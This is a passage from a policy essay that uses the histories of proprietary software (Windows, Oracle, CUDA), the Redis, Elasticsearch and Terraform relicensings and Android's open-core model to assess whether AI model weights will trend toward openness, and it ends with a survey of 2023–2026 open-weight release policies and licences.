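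Activant Capital's *Open Source Generative AI* (2025) takes PostgreSQL as proof that open-source software can gain ground on proprietary software, because 80 per cent of the features at no cost became very attractive once databases had matured. (It wrongly counts MySQL as closed. MySQL has had an open-source licence since 2000, and Oracle has owned it since buying Sun.) The paper's account of PostgreSQL is fair for new projects, so Oracle is the weakest of the three counterexamples. But after thirty years of good free alternatives, Oracle's own database is still proprietary and still on the market.

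### CUDA, the counterexample inside AI

Nvidia released CUDA in 2007 so that programmers could use its graphics chips for calculations other than graphics. An ordinary processor has a few powerful cores, while a graphics chip has thousands of simple ones that can do the same operation on different numbers at once. With CUDA, a programmer writes a short function called a kernel, and Nvidia's compiler turns it into instructions that thousands of threads run in parallel. Training a neural network is mostly multiplying big tables of numbers, which suits graphics chips well because they can do many of the multiplications at once.

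Most AI developers rely on kernels from Nvidia's libraries, such as cuBLAS for multiplying matrices and cuDNN for standard neural network operations, rather than writing their own. Nvidia's engineers retune these libraries for each new chip, so existing programs often run faster on new hardware with little extra work. Researchers began using CUDA for neural networks early, universities taught it, and the main AI frameworks developed around it. A developer who switches to another company's chips has to find replacements for the libraries, as well as people who know how to fix those replacements when they fail.

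CUDA had an open rival almost at once in OpenCL, a standard that Apple proposed and an industry group published in 2008. OpenCL code was meant to run on any company's chips, but it didn't run fast on all of them, and OpenCL never had deep-learning libraries as good as Nvidia's. AMD, Nvidia's nearest competitor in graphics chips, followed in 2016 with ROCm, which is mostly open source.

Chip sales are a rough measure of how well CUDA has kept its position, since CUDA is only one reason people buy Nvidia's chips. Nvidia reported $115.2 billion in data-centre revenue for the year to January 2025, including networking equipment, while AMD put its 2024 sales of AI chips at more than $5 billion. Both figures are now almost two years old.

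CUDA is free to download because it complements the chips Nvidia makes its money from. Nvidia keeps the code proprietary because opening it would help AMD run the same programs. Nvidia also supports open-weight models, which mostly run on its hardware.

Nvidia has opened a few parts of its software. It published the source of its Linux kernel driver modules in 2022. NCCL, which moves data between chips, and CUTLASS, a set of building blocks for fast matrix code, are also open. These help customers connect and tune Nvidia's hardware. The core of cuBLAS and cuDNN has stayed closed, and as of 2024 CUDA's licence barred users from decompiling the output of its tools to translate it for other companies' chips.

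AMD tries to make it easier to move away from CUDA. Its ROCm software includes HIP, a programming interface so similar to CUDA's that a tool can convert much existing code by renaming functions. The converted code may still be slow, because the fastest kernels depend on details of one company's chip.

PyTorch, an open-source framework that began at Facebook, weakens the tie in a different way. When a researcher's code multiplies two matrices, PyTorch calls Nvidia's library on an Nvidia chip or AMD's on an AMD chip, so the code hardly changes from one to the other. Triton, which OpenAI released in 2021, does something similar for people who need a kernel that no library contains. They write the kernel in a language resembling Python, and an open compiler compiles it for either company's chips. Since 2023 PyTorch has been able to generate Triton kernels automatically.

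The tie to CUDA is therefore much weaker for someone running a standard model than for a lab trying to get the last 20 per cent of speed from a new chip. The biggest buyers can afford to work around it altogether. Google trains its Gemini models on chips it designed itself, Anthropic uses Google's and Amazon's chips alongside Nvidia's, and OpenAI agreed in October 2025 to buy a very large quantity from AMD. But Google's and Amazon's chips are also proprietary, so leaving CUDA often means depending on another company's closed hardware.

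### "Not really infrastructure" and "not yet"

Defenders of inevitability who say that these products were never infrastructure need a reason other than that the products stayed proprietary. Activant Capital offers one, arguing that infrastructure tends to open because its users are technical, care about cost and want to customise it, and that Windows is different because ordinary PC users aren't like that. This explains Windows well but CUDA much less well, because CUDA's users are among the most technical in the world and spend enormous sums on chips. Anyone who excludes CUDA as part of the chip, or Oracle Database as a business application, could exclude AI models by the same reasoning.

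Defenders of inevitability can also reply that all three will open eventually. PostgreSQL's rise is decent evidence for this, and perhaps Triton's is too, but a forecast with no date can't be proven wrong. Linux took roughly fifteen years to go from a student's project to replacing much of proprietary Unix. Windows has led the desktop for about twice that long, Oracle's database is 47 years old, and CUDA is 19. Defenders should name a year and a measure, such as the share of AI computing that runs without closed software from a chip maker. Lawmakers would need the year in any case, because a safety rule has to work during the decades before these products open.

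### What kept them closed

Microsoft, Oracle and Nvidia could all fund continuous improvement with revenue from the product or the hardware it helped to sell. Their circumstances otherwise differed. Windows came preinstalled and had applications that ran nowhere else, and Microsoft could price it with the future in mind. Oracle's customers had old data and programs that were expensive and risky to move, which protected Oracle far better among existing customers than new ones. Nvidia owned both the chips and the software, and kept releasing faster chips that its own libraries supported first.

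A company that uses an AI model through a standard interface can often try another in an afternoon, although it still has to test the results and rewrite some instructions. In Casadesus-Masanell and Ghemawat's model, this is a high drop-out rate, which means an installed base offers little protection. Closed AI developers would then have to depend more, as Nvidia has, on a product that is sufficiently better than the free one for customers to keep paying for it.

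## Redis, Elasticsearch and Terraform: open code and closed cloud services

Windows, Oracle's database and the core of CUDA have never been open. Elasticsearch, Terraform and Redis started out open and became popular infrastructure, but the companies behind them then switched to more restrictive licences. Two of the three later brought back an open licence. Their history shows that software doesn't always move towards openness. The licence changes began with the way cloud companies sell programs.

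### Selling a program without handing it over

Suppose an online shop keeps its customers' baskets in Redis, a program that holds data in a computer's memory so that websites can fetch it quickly. The shop could download Redis for free, install it on a server and pay somebody to look after it. Or it could order Redis as a service from Amazon, which would run the program on its own machines and give the shop an address to send requests to. Amazon's own software would set up the machines, make backups, replace failed hardware and work out the bill. The shop could fetch its data through the service, but it would not receive a copy of Redis or of Amazon's software.

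Copyleft licences, such as Linux's GPL, require source code only from people who distribute a program. A cloud company that keeps its version on its own servers doesn't have to give its customers the code. *Open Source at a Crossroads* (Kula, Reid and Treude, 2025) describes how this works for MySQL, which is under the GPL. A company that ships MySQL inside a product and wants to keep the product's code private has to buy a commercial licence from Oracle. Amazon runs Aurora, its MySQL-compatible database, for its customers and never ships it to them, so it can keep Aurora's code private without buying that licence.

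The Affero GPL, or AGPL, closes part of this gap. Anyone who runs a modified version of a program on a server for other people must offer them the source code of that version, as *The Prevalence and Impact of Licenses in Open Software Projects* (2026) explains. But a host that runs the program unmodified doesn't have to publish anything, and the AGPL doesn't normally cover separate programs for backups or billing. So a cloud company can comply fully without disclosing most of what makes its service convenient.

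MongoDB, which makes a popular database, went further in October 2018 by replacing the AGPL with its own licence, the Server Side Public License (SSPL). Under the SSPL, anyone who offers the program as a service must publish the source code of the entire service, including the software for management, monitoring, backup and hosting, even if they haven't changed the program. Kula and colleagues point out that some hosts can't comply even if they want to, because their systems include other companies' proprietary software. In practice, a cloud company has to make a deal with the program's owner or stop offering it. The Open Source Initiative doesn't accept the SSPL as an open-source licence, and Elastic's *License change clarification* acknowledges this.

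| Program | Change took effect | Licence before | Licence after | Open fork |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MongoDB | October 2018 | AGPL | SSPL | No lasting fork |
| Elasticsearch | February 2021 | Apache 2.0 | SSPL or Elastic License | OpenSearch (Apache 2.0) |
| Terraform | August 2023 | Mozilla Public License (MPL) 2.0 | Business Source License (BSL) 1.1 | OpenTofu (MPL 2.0) |
| Redis | March 2024 | BSD 3-clause | SSPLv1 or Redis Source Available License (RSALv2) | Valkey (BSD 3-clause) |

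Elasticsearch and Redis had permissive licences, so cloud companies could offer them as services without sharing any code. Switching to the GPL wouldn't have helped, because it requires companies to share source code only when they distribute the software, and running it as a cloud service doesn't count as distribution.

Openness also cost these companies more than it had when they were young and had few sales to lose. Once a program is popular, a cloud company can sell it to customers who already rent its servers, without having paid to develop it. Grafana Labs' *Everything You Need to Know About the OSS Licensing War, Part 2* (2019) calls Amazon "a truly formidable competitor" in such cases, even for the company that wrote the program.

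### Elasticsearch: a quarrel with Amazon

Elasticsearch is software that searches large collections of text and records. Shay Banon released it as open source in 2010 and co-founded the company Elastic two years later. Amazon began selling it as the "Amazon Elasticsearch Service" in 2015.

Banon announced the new licences in January 2021, in Elastic's *Doubling down on open, Part II*. He wrote that some cloud providers were selling open-source products as services without contributing back, diverting money that would have funded further development. In a follow-up post, Elastic's *Amazon*, he identified Amazon as the provider he meant. He accused it of misusing the Elasticsearch trademark and recalled that its chief technology officer had tweeted, wrongly, that the service was a collaboration with Elastic.

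Amazon's cloud business, AWS, replied in *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch*. It listed nine changes it had sent to Elastic and quoted Elastic's 2018 promise never to alter the licence of its Apache code. Amazon's contribution was small, however. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) found that Elastic's employees wrote 96 per cent of the lines added in the year before the licence change. Only three outsiders made ten or more commits (recorded changes to the code), and together they wrote less than 1 per cent of the added lines.

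Elastic could change the licence on its own because of an agreement with its contributors. According to a critic quoted in InfoQ (2021), 1,573 people had kept the copyright in their contributions but had allowed Elastic to distribute them without restriction. Linux's contributors have given nobody such permission, so no company could change Linux's licence on its own.

Amazon took the last version of Elasticsearch under the Apache licence and released it as OpenSearch in April 2021. In the first year, seven Amazon employees wrote 80 per cent of the added lines. Amazon's most active employees still wrote 63 per cent in the year to September 2024, when the company handed OpenSearch to the Linux Foundation. For over three years, the restricted version and the open one each depended mostly on a single company.

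Elastic and Amazon settled their trademark dispute in February 2022. In August 2024 Elastic added the AGPL as a third licence option for the free parts of its code, which made them open source again. Banon wrote that the earlier change of licence had been painful but that "it worked", because Amazon was now fully invested in its own fork and most of the confusion had gone. Other companies can again host Elasticsearch if they follow the AGPL. Elastic could risk allowing this because Amazon, its most dangerous competitor, had already moved to its fork.

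An effect on revenue is harder to find. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) found that revenue at MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp, Terraform's owner, grew at about the same rate after their licence changes as before. That is only three companies, and nobody knows whether their growth would have slowed without the changes. SiliconANGLE's *After posting a solid earnings beat, Elastic's stock bounced higher* (2026) reports that Elastic's revenue in the quarter to July 2026 was $478 million, up 15 per cent in a year, but that it made a net loss of $16.7 million. Much of Elastic's business is now hosting. In the quarter to October 2025, its own cloud service brought in $206 million of its $423 million in revenue, according to Elastic (2025).

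### Terraform: smaller rivals

Terraform is a tool for setting up computing systems. An engineer writes a text file listing the servers, networks and databases a company needs, and Terraform creates them on whichever cloud the company uses. HashiCorp (2023) announced on 10 August 2023 that it would license all future releases of Terraform and its other main products under the Business Source License.

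HashiCorp gave a reason similar to Elastic's, but it described the big cloud providers as partners and complained about "other vendors" that made money from open-source projects without contributing much. Some of its competitors were fairly small companies, such as Spacelift and Env0, which sold services for running Terraform.

The new licence is milder than the SSPL in some ways. Under HashiCorp's *Business Source License*, anybody may use Terraform in production, but may not offer it to others as a hosted or embedded product that competes with HashiCorp's paid versions. Each release also becomes open source under the MPL four years after publication. In a manifesto quoted by Willison (2023), critics objected that these terms were vague and that every business using Terraform now had to wonder whether it counted as a competitor.

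By the time the critics started a fork, over 100 companies and 1,000 individuals had backed the manifesto. The fork became OpenTofu, a Linux Foundation project. In its first year, 31 people from 11 organisations made at least five commits each, and Spacelift's employees wrote more than half of the added lines. According to Foster, none of OpenTofu's contributors had worked on Terraform before, so they had to learn the code from scratch.

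They were new to it because outsiders had contributed very little to Terraform's development, even though its licence was open. In the year before the licence change, only two outsiders made five or more commits, and together they added 84 lines. HashiCorp therefore lost almost nothing when it lost outside help. RedMonk reported that the company's market value fell after the change, but IBM still paid $6.4 billion for it in 2025.

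### Redis: losing the outside contributors

Redis, the company that owns the program, promised in 2018 to keep it under the BSD licence. In March 2024 it changed the licence for version 7.4 and all later versions. Redis (2024) said it sponsored most of the development, but most of its commercial sales went through the largest cloud providers, which profited from its investment. The company told ITPro, in *Redis insists license changes were the "only way to compete*", that a major American company had just discovered it had been using Redis for years but paying Google for it.

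The company's claim about development is doubtful. In the year before the change, twelve outsiders with at least five commits each made 54 per cent of the commits, and six Redis employees who met the same threshold made 28 per cent. Redis employees added 80 per cent of the new lines, but Foster notes that a few very large changes inflated this figure.

Eight days after Redis announced its licence change, the Linux Foundation (2024) launched Valkey, a fork of Redis 7.2.4 under the old BSD licence. Amazon, Google, Oracle, Ericsson and Snap backed it, while Microsoft reached an agreement with Redis and kept selling the original. Over the next six months, no outside contributor made five or more commits to Redis. Valkey had 29 contributors who made at least five commits, and 18 of them had previously worked on Redis.

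Redis added the AGPL as a licence option on 1 May 2025, starting with version 8. Its chief executive wrote in *Redis is now available under the AGPLv3 open source license* (Trollope, 2025) that the company's earlier licence change had achieved its goal, because Amazon and Google now maintained their own fork, but that it had "hurt our relationship with the Redis community".

Estimates of Valkey's lead over Redis in development activity vary. *Community Erosion Post License Change* (Visser, 2025) found an average of 80 pull requests a month for Valkey in 2025 and 42 for Redis. Percona, which published this analysis, sells support for Valkey. *Two Years of Valkey* (RedMonk, 2026) counted commits and found a much smaller lead, with the number of active contributors usually differing by fewer than ten. It also warns that these counts do not measure how many people use either program. A 2024 Percona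 survey found that 75 per cent of Redis users were considering a move, but many of them may not have moved.

### Old versions stay open

None of these companies could take back the code it had already released. Redis confirmed that anyone may keep using the earlier versions under the BSD licence indefinitely, and Amazon kept offering 18 versions of Elasticsearch that the new terms didn't cover. Developers also can't take back model weights that people have already downloaded.

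An old version of a program loses value, though, if nobody repairs it. HashiCorp told competing vendors that they could no longer use its bug fixes or security patches, and Redis said it would provide critical patches for the BSD-licensed versions only until it released version 9. The right to continue a project is most valuable to those who can pay programmers, as Amazon could. Foster counted about 18 projects that companies had moved to restrictive licences since 2018 but found only five lasting forks, all prompted by the licence changes at Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis. Most users of the other projects presumably accepted the new terms or switched to other software.

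Competition from cloud companies is no longer the only reason to close a project. At a press conference in May 2026, the chief executive of the scheduling company Cal.com said that it had stopped being open source because AI had become very good at finding security flaws in code. A security firm had told Cal.com that open software was five to ten times easier to hack. In the transcript, published by apenwarr (2026) as *Web Summit Vancouver 2026*, he admitted that closing the code wasn't a complete solution. Attackers can still study the old versions, so the protection grows only as Cal.com replaces its old code.

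### Who runs the service

AWS's *Valkey turns two* reports that tens of thousands of customers have moved hundreds of thousands of clusters (groups of machines that work as one system) to Valkey on ElastiCache, Amazon's hosted caching service. Amazon has an interest in making Valkey look successful, but it knows what its own customers run. Many of these customers were already using Redis on ElastiCache, so Amazon continued to hold their data and bill them after they switched software.

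Openness still gives customers some protection. More than ten companies sell Valkey as a service, including Google, Oracle and Alibaba, so a customer unhappy with Amazon's prices can switch to another provider without rewriting its application. It would still have to move its data and set up security and monitoring again, ideally without taking its website offline. If Amazon closed the customer's account overnight, the right to download Valkey would be of little immediate help. A cloud company can therefore have a lot of power over people who use open code, which is why a government might want to place legal duties on it.

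Kubernetes is an open-source program that runs other programs across many machines and restarts them when they fail. Google released it in 2014 and soon gave it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation, now part of the Linux Foundation. Because its owner is neutral, no single company can relicense it as Elastic and Redis relicensed their software. P3 Institute describes the gift as an attack on Amazon, which was far ahead in cloud computing and whose customers found it hard to leave. A common program for running applications on any cloud would make leaving easier.

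Kubernetes became the standard, and surveys that P3 Institute cites found 82 per cent of organisations running it in production. Amazon had to support it because customers demanded it. But many of those customers rent Kubernetes as a ready-made service from Amazon, Microsoft or Google, and the three companies still rank in the same order as in 2014. Synergy Research Group estimates that in 2025 Amazon had roughly 30 per cent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 20 per cent and Google 13 per cent. By the end of that year, Amazon's cloud business was bringing in revenue at a rate of $142 billion a year.

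## Android: an open system with a proprietary layer on top

Google gave Kubernetes to a neutral foundation, but it kept control of Android, its open-source operating system for phones and tablets. Anyone may copy Android, change it and sell the result without paying Google. Yet most Android phone makers follow Google's rules because they want its proprietary apps and services, which makes Android an example of open core. About 80 per cent of smart mobile devices worldwide ran Android in 2018, according to the European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018).

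### The base and the licensed layer

The open part of Android is the Android Open Source Project (AOSP), which contains what a phone needs to start up, connect to a network and run apps. Google publishes it under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, and Samsung's One UI is one of many customised versions, according to Android Authority's *Google will develop the Android OS fully in private, and here's why* (2025). Android's Linux kernel is under the GPL, so Google has to publish its changes to it.

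The proprietary part includes the Play Store, Google Search, the Chrome browser and a set of programming interfaces, which are ready-made functions that apps can call. A taxi app may use Google's interfaces to draw a map and to alert passengers when the car arrives. On a phone without them, the map may stay blank until the app's developer writes a replacement. The gap between these interfaces and the open code kept growing from 2011 to 2018, which Google didn't contest in court, according to the *Judgment of the Court (Second Chamber)* (2026) of the CJEU, the European Union's highest court. Holwerda (2026), in *Google takes next big leap in killing AOSP*, calls AOSP (the Android Open Source Project) on its own "simply unusable for 99% of smartphone users". He is a fierce critic of Google and the number is rhetorical, but few people would want a phone that ran only AOSP.

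Until 2018, a phone maker that wanted Android's proprietary layer had to sign two contracts. The first, an anti-fragmentation agreement, required every Android device it sold to meet Google's compatibility standard and pass Google's tests, including devices that had no Google apps. It could then sign a distribution agreement, which gave it the Play Store on condition that it also preinstalled Google Search and Chrome. Under an optional third contract, Google shared advertising revenue with phone makers and network operators that didn't preinstall a rival search service.

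None of these conditions is in the Apache licence. Google could impose them because buyers expected to find the Play Store on a new phone and couldn't lawfully download it themselves.

### Amazon and Huawei without Google

Amazon has sold tablets with Fire OS, its own fork of Android, since 2011. They come with Amazon's app store instead of Google's, which is good enough for a cheap tablet that people buy mainly for films and books but was not good enough for a phone. Amazon launched the Fire Phone in 2014 without Google Maps or the Play Store, and within months it took a $170 million charge, largely for unsold phones.

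Amazon also asked other manufacturers to make Fire OS devices. Six of the largest refused and told Amazon that doing so would clearly breach their anti-fragmentation agreements, according to evidence recounted by the CJEU. A manufacturer that made even one Fire model would have risked losing the Play Store on all its phones. Google argued that Fire OS had failed for other reasons, including its lack of the Play Store. The EU's General Court, which heard the case first, replied that those reasons also depended on Google's commercial policy. That may be a good legal answer, but it leaves open how much of Fire OS's failure came from the contracts and how much from the missing apps.

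Huawei's experience helps to separate the effect of Android's open code (AOSP) from that of Google's proprietary apps. In May 2019 the US government put Huawei on a trade blacklist, and Google had to stop supplying its apps for new Huawei models. Huawei could still use AOSP, because the code was public. It was then the world's second-largest phone maker, shipping about 240 million phones that year, and it had factories, shops and a well-known brand. Its Mate 30, released that September, ran Android with no Play Store, and Huawei spent heavily on its own store and interfaces to fill the gap.

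Huawei's phone sales collapsed outside China but held up at first in China, because phones there already came without Google's services. The company's later decline is harder to interpret because in 2020 the United States also cut off its supply of advanced chips, and Huawei sold its cheaper brand, Honor. But the first-year gap between China and other markets is good evidence that losing Google's apps was enough to seriously hurt sales.

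The American government couldn't take back Android's open code, but it could restrict a company's use of it by ordering Google to withhold the proprietary layer that foreign customers wanted. This probably worked only once, because Huawei went on to develop HarmonyOS. The version it released in 2024 no longer runs Android apps, so Google has nothing to withhold from it.

### The European Commission's case

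The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, received a complaint about Google's conduct in 2013 and ruled against the company on 18 July 2018. It found that Google had broken the law by

- requiring phone makers to install Google Search and Chrome in order to get the Play Store;
- paying some large manufacturers and network operators to install no rival search service on any of their Android devices;
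- forbidding manufacturers that installed Google's apps to sell even one device with an unapproved fork.

The European Commission argued that Google had used all three to protect its search engine, which earns most of its money. Its evidence included a comparison from 2016. People used Google for more than 95 per cent of searches on Android devices, which came with Google Search preinstalled, and for less than 25 per cent on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing. The two groups of buyers may have differed in other ways, but their preferences alone are unlikely to explain a gap of more than 70 percentage points.

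It fined Google €4.34 billion and gave it 90 days to stop. The fine came from a simple formula:

*fine = 11% × relevant sales in 2017 × (7.52 years + 1)*

The sales were Google's revenue from search advertising on Android devices in Europe, and the extra 1 was a surcharge to deter other companies. The multiplier is about 0.94, so Google had to pay slightly less than one year's revenue from this business for practices that had lasted seven and a half years.

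In September 2022 the General Court upheld most of the decision but annulled the part about payments for exclusivity, because the Commission had made mistakes in its economic test of those payments and had denied Google a hearing on it. The court recalculated the fine by a different method and set it at €4.125 billion. Google appealed again. The case ended on 2 July 2026, thirteen years after the first complaint, when the Court of Justice dismissed the appeal and confirmed that amount (CJEU, *Google Android*, 2026).

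The Commission wrote that its decision "does not question the open source model", and it let Google continue to set technical requirements for devices that carry Google's apps. But it prohibited Google from using those apps to control devices that don't carry them. Google replied that without such control Android would split into incompatible versions, which would damage Google's reputation. The General Court thought Google could protect its reputation in milder ways, for instance by forbidding makers of incompatible forks to use the Android name. Google also complained that others would profit from its technology for free, and the court answered that this was a consequence of Google's choice to publish the code.

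A safety rule could work within the same limit. A company may attach conditions to its own proprietary services, but if it is dominant, it may have trouble in Europe defending a contract that stops its partners from selling anything else.

In October 2018 Google began letting manufacturers in Europe sell phones running Android forks alongside phones with its apps, and started charging for the apps there. No fork has since become a major rival on European phones. Perhaps the change came too late, or the lack of Google's apps had always been a bigger obstacle to forks than Google's contractual restrictions.

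### Development behind closed doors

For years Google kept two main versions of Android's code, one public and one that only companies with a licence for its apps could see. Google did most of the work in the private version but developed some parts, such as the Bluetooth software, in public. Combining the two versions caused constant conflicts. For example, when an engineer added an accessibility setting to the end of a list in the public version, the list in the private version had a different length, and somebody had to reconcile them.

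In March 2025 Google told Android Authority that it would move all development to the private version, but would still publish the code of each new release and review outsiders' contributions (*Android OS development is going fully private*, 2025). But an outsider who can see only code that is weeks or months old will often be fixing something that Google has already changed.

The wait grew longer in 2026, when Google cut its source releases from four a year to two, as Android Authority's *Google will now only release Android source code twice a year* (2026) reported. Google said this would simplify its work and give developers more stable code. Security patches still come out monthly. *Google releases Android 17 QPR2 source code* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that Google published the code for Android 17's second quarterly update in early December, its first full source release since June, and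 that the next is due with Android 18 in the second quarter of 2027.

Developers of independent versions of Android have complained most. In September, the developers of GrapheneOS, a version built for privacy and security, accused Google of withholding features and security fixes from other manufacturers and from projects based on AOSP. They had adapted their system to the new code by the time of the December report, but had to reverse-engineer some changes to the drivers for Google's Pixel phones. According to GrapheneOS's account in Holwerda (2026), *Google hammers another, extremely petty nail*, Google had stopped offering the Pixel driver code as an instant download and made developers request it through a form, which lengthened the wait from hours to weeks.

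Android is still open source by the usual definition, since anyone may use, change and sell the code that Google publishes. Holwerda goes too far in concluding that it no longer really is. But a phone maker with a licence from Google now gets the current code as well as the apps, while everyone else may wait half a year for that code. Google has made its licence more valuable without changing the terms of the open code.

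### Identity checks for app developers

Android users have always been able to install apps from outside the Play Store (sideloading). Criminals exploit this, for example by phoning someone, posing as their bank and persuading them to install a fake security app. Google's response is to require app developers to prove who they are, even if they never use its store.

Keverenge (2026) reports in *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here* that the rules took effect in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand on 30 September 2026. Google and six other companies that run app stores, including Samsung and Xiaomi, will start extending them to the rest of the world in January 2027. The rules apply to certified devices, which Google has approved to carry its apps, running Android 7 (released in 2016) or later.

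People can still install unverified apps, but Google has made it slow. *Android's controversial sideloading rules go global in January* (Simons, 2026) describes a process in which a user has to find a setting in the developer menu, confirm that nobody is pressuring them, restart the phone and wait 24 hours before they can allow such apps for a week or indefinitely. The delay makes sense against a scammer who needs to keep the victim on the phone, but it does much less to stop someone who has decided to install a harmful app and can wait a day.

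The Keep Android Open campaign warns that Google will block unregistered developers' apps on every device, "with no opt-out". But the 24-hour procedure is an opt-out, and the rules don't cover uncertified devices. The campaign's other objections are stronger. Developers have to hand over identity documents and accept Google's terms even to give an app away on their own website, though Google's limited accounts for students and hobbyists may help with this. Many users will also give up before the 24 hours are over.

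According to Google, registered apps already account for over 99 per cent of Android installations. The rest, fewer than 10,000 in every million, are likely to include the fake banking apps. The figure suggests that the checks will bother few ordinary users. Whether they reduce fraud will depend on how many scammers register under stolen identities or persuade victims to wait, and two months in four countries is too short a time to tell.

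### Could AI have a Play Store?

Google can introduce identity checks on billions of Android phones without changing the open-source licence that lets anyone copy the base system. A government could order Google to make such checks, and they would cover nearly everyone who wants an ordinary phone. They would not cover phones running GrapheneOS, Amazon's tablets or most phones in China, which either do without Google's proprietary layer or use a substitute.

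An AI developer could try to copy this arrangement by publishing a model's weights but offering the best tools for it, such as web search, long-term memory and connections to office software, only as a hosted service. Companies that wanted the tools would have to accept conditions on safeguards. This might work quite well for businesses that want a finished product with support. Phone app stores could also be used to enforce safeguards, since Apple and Google can remove a chatbot app whether its model is open or closed. However, the same chatbot can still run on a website.

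The comparison fails mainly because a model depends much less on other software than a phone does. A phone without the Play Store lacks thousands of apps that other companies wrote, and neither Amazon nor Huawei could quickly replace them. A model can answer questions and write code with only its weights and suitable hardware. Most useful tools for models also have open versions, so no AI company has a proprietary layer that everybody needs.

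Someone who wants an AI model's help with a cyberattack can also do without the proprietary layer more easily than Amazon or Huawei could. Losing Google's apps hurt those companies because they wanted millions of ordinary customers. The attacker has no customers to lose and may need only one good answer. Updates matter less to the attacker too, because an old model can still do whatever it could do when it was released, while a phone that gets no security patches becomes risky for its owner.

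AI agents that act on other people's websites may come closer to the Android case. Some banking apps check with Google that a phone is certified and won't run if it isn't, which gives people a reason to stay with certified phones. Banks and shops could likewise accept agents only from services that meet certain safety conditions. An agent running on downloaded weights would then have trouble moving money or placing orders there, though its owner could still use it for tasks that don't need anyone else's permission.

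## AI models since 2023: a market of open and closed weights

Most large AI developers now publish the weights of some models and keep others private, much as Google publishes Android's base but keeps proprietary the apps that make people want an Android phone. Several of these developers have changed which kinds of models they publish more than once.

### Release policies from GPT-1 to Amazon Ergo

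OpenAI published the weights of GPT-1 in 2018. In 2019 it withheld GPT-2 for nine months, partly for fear of spam and racist output. It kept GPT-3 closed in 2020 and published the weights of gpt-oss in 2025, as RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* recounts. Its strongest models are still closed.

Meta launched its Llama models in February 2023 and became the best-known American supporter of open weights, but it took longer to publish the weights of later models. Llama 2's weights came out on the day Meta announced the model and Llama 3.1's after 96 days, by RedMonk's count. Meta never released the weights of a larger model called Behemoth. In spring 2026 it introduced Muse Spark as a closed model, "not suitable for open sourcing". By August Mark Zuckerberg had argued in an essay that American open models should be the best in the world, and Meta had promised to open a later version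 of Spark. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the essay accompanied Muse Glimmer, a group of small models for laptops that Meta had distilled from Spark.

Meta kept the promise on 15 October with Muse Spark Open. The model has 816 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and can run on two top-end Apple desktop computers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). But Kitson notes in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) that by then Meta had a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, which it wants to keep proprietary.

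The Chinese company DeepSeek has been more consistent in releasing open weights. It published the weights of an impressive model on Christmas Day 2024, and a sell-off on 27 January 2025 briefly cut Nvidia's market value by more than half a trillion dollars. DeepSeek still releases its models under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use them commercially.

For years Alibaba, the Chinese shopping and cloud company, published its smaller Qwen models and sold the largest, called Max, only as a service. Computer Weekly's *Alibaba unveils Qwen 3.7 Max at inaugural Singapore conference* still describes the spring 2026 model as proprietary. On 13 August 2026 Alibaba published a Max-sized model for the first time, with 2.4 trillion parameters, according to Wallstreetcn's *2.4T参数，Qwen 3.8模型开源，国产超大模型架构走向趋同*. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, had published the even larger Kimi K3 two weeks earlier. In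 November it published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) calls the company's flagship.

Amazon made perhaps the most surprising turn. Matt Garman, who runs its cloud business, told analysts in 2025 that he wouldn't give away a model that had cost billions to build. On 1 December 2026, Amazon published the weights of Ergo. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) ranks it first among American models that anyone can download. Mistral is still the main open-weight developer in Europe. *The Structural Case for Open-Source AI* (Gee, 2026) counts five open model families as having reached frontier quality, and Mistral's is the only one that isn't Chinese.

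### Licences that charge the hosts

Anyone can download these models, but several of the new licences restrict who may sell access to them. Moonshot AI's July 2025 licence for Kimi K2 required only that very large commercial products display the model's name (Willison, 2026). Its K3 licence, published a year later, adds a condition for companies that offer "Model as a Service", meaning that they run the model for customers who control its inputs. Such a company needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have total revenue above $20 million in any twelve months.

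The licence counts the company's revenue from all sources. Huxiu's *开源模型们不想让所有人都免费使用了* (2026) gives the example of a start-up that earns $19 million a year entirely from selling model access and owes nothing. A cloud giant that has just begun to offer K3 needs an agreement immediately. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models is above it. A bank that runs K3 for its own staff is exempt.

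Alibaba's licence for the 2.4-trillion-parameter Qwen model also covers "AI work assistants", chiefly programming and office tools, which would compete with Alibaba's own. Only companies above a $50 million threshold need permission. Alibaba dropped the threshold for an experimental Qwen model released two weeks later, so companies of any size in either business need permission to use it.

| Model | Who needs a separate agreement for commercial use |
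|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Nobody (MIT licence) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Nobody (Apache 2.0 licence) |
| Kimi K3 | Hosts whose group revenue exceeds $20 million a year |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | Hosts and sellers of work assistants whose group revenue exceeds $50 million a year |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | All hosts and sellers of work assistants |
| MiniMax M3 | Sellers of products with revenue above $20 million a year |

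Alibaba comes closest to open core. Its 27-billion-parameter model is fully open and attracts developers, while the licence protects its largest model. The service it sells as Qwen3.8-Max also does more than the downloadable weights. Qwen's model card lists image input and a longer default context (the amount of text the model can take in at once) among the extras. Meta's arrangement is looser, with an older model open and a better one closed.

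Huxiu compares the new licences to those of MongoDB, Elastic and HashiCorp. But users of those companies' software could fork the last open version and keep improving it, as Amazon and others did with Redis. Someone who dislikes the K3 licence can keep using and fine-tuning K2, but can't develop it into K3 without paying for another huge training run. Moonshot is restrained by competition from similar models under freer licences, such as DeepSeek's. MiniMax, another Chinese developer, seems to have felt this pressure. In April 2026 it banned all commercial use of its M2.7 model without written permission, but two months later it allowed smaller businesses to use M3 commercially.

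A model licence may also be harder to enforce. According to RedMonk, no court has settled whether copyright covers weights. If it doesn't, a licence that relies on copyright has little legal basis. Even a valid licence won't stop a criminal who has downloaded the weights, so the new terms do very little for safety, though they matter a great deal to Microsoft.

### Who pays for a model that others can download?

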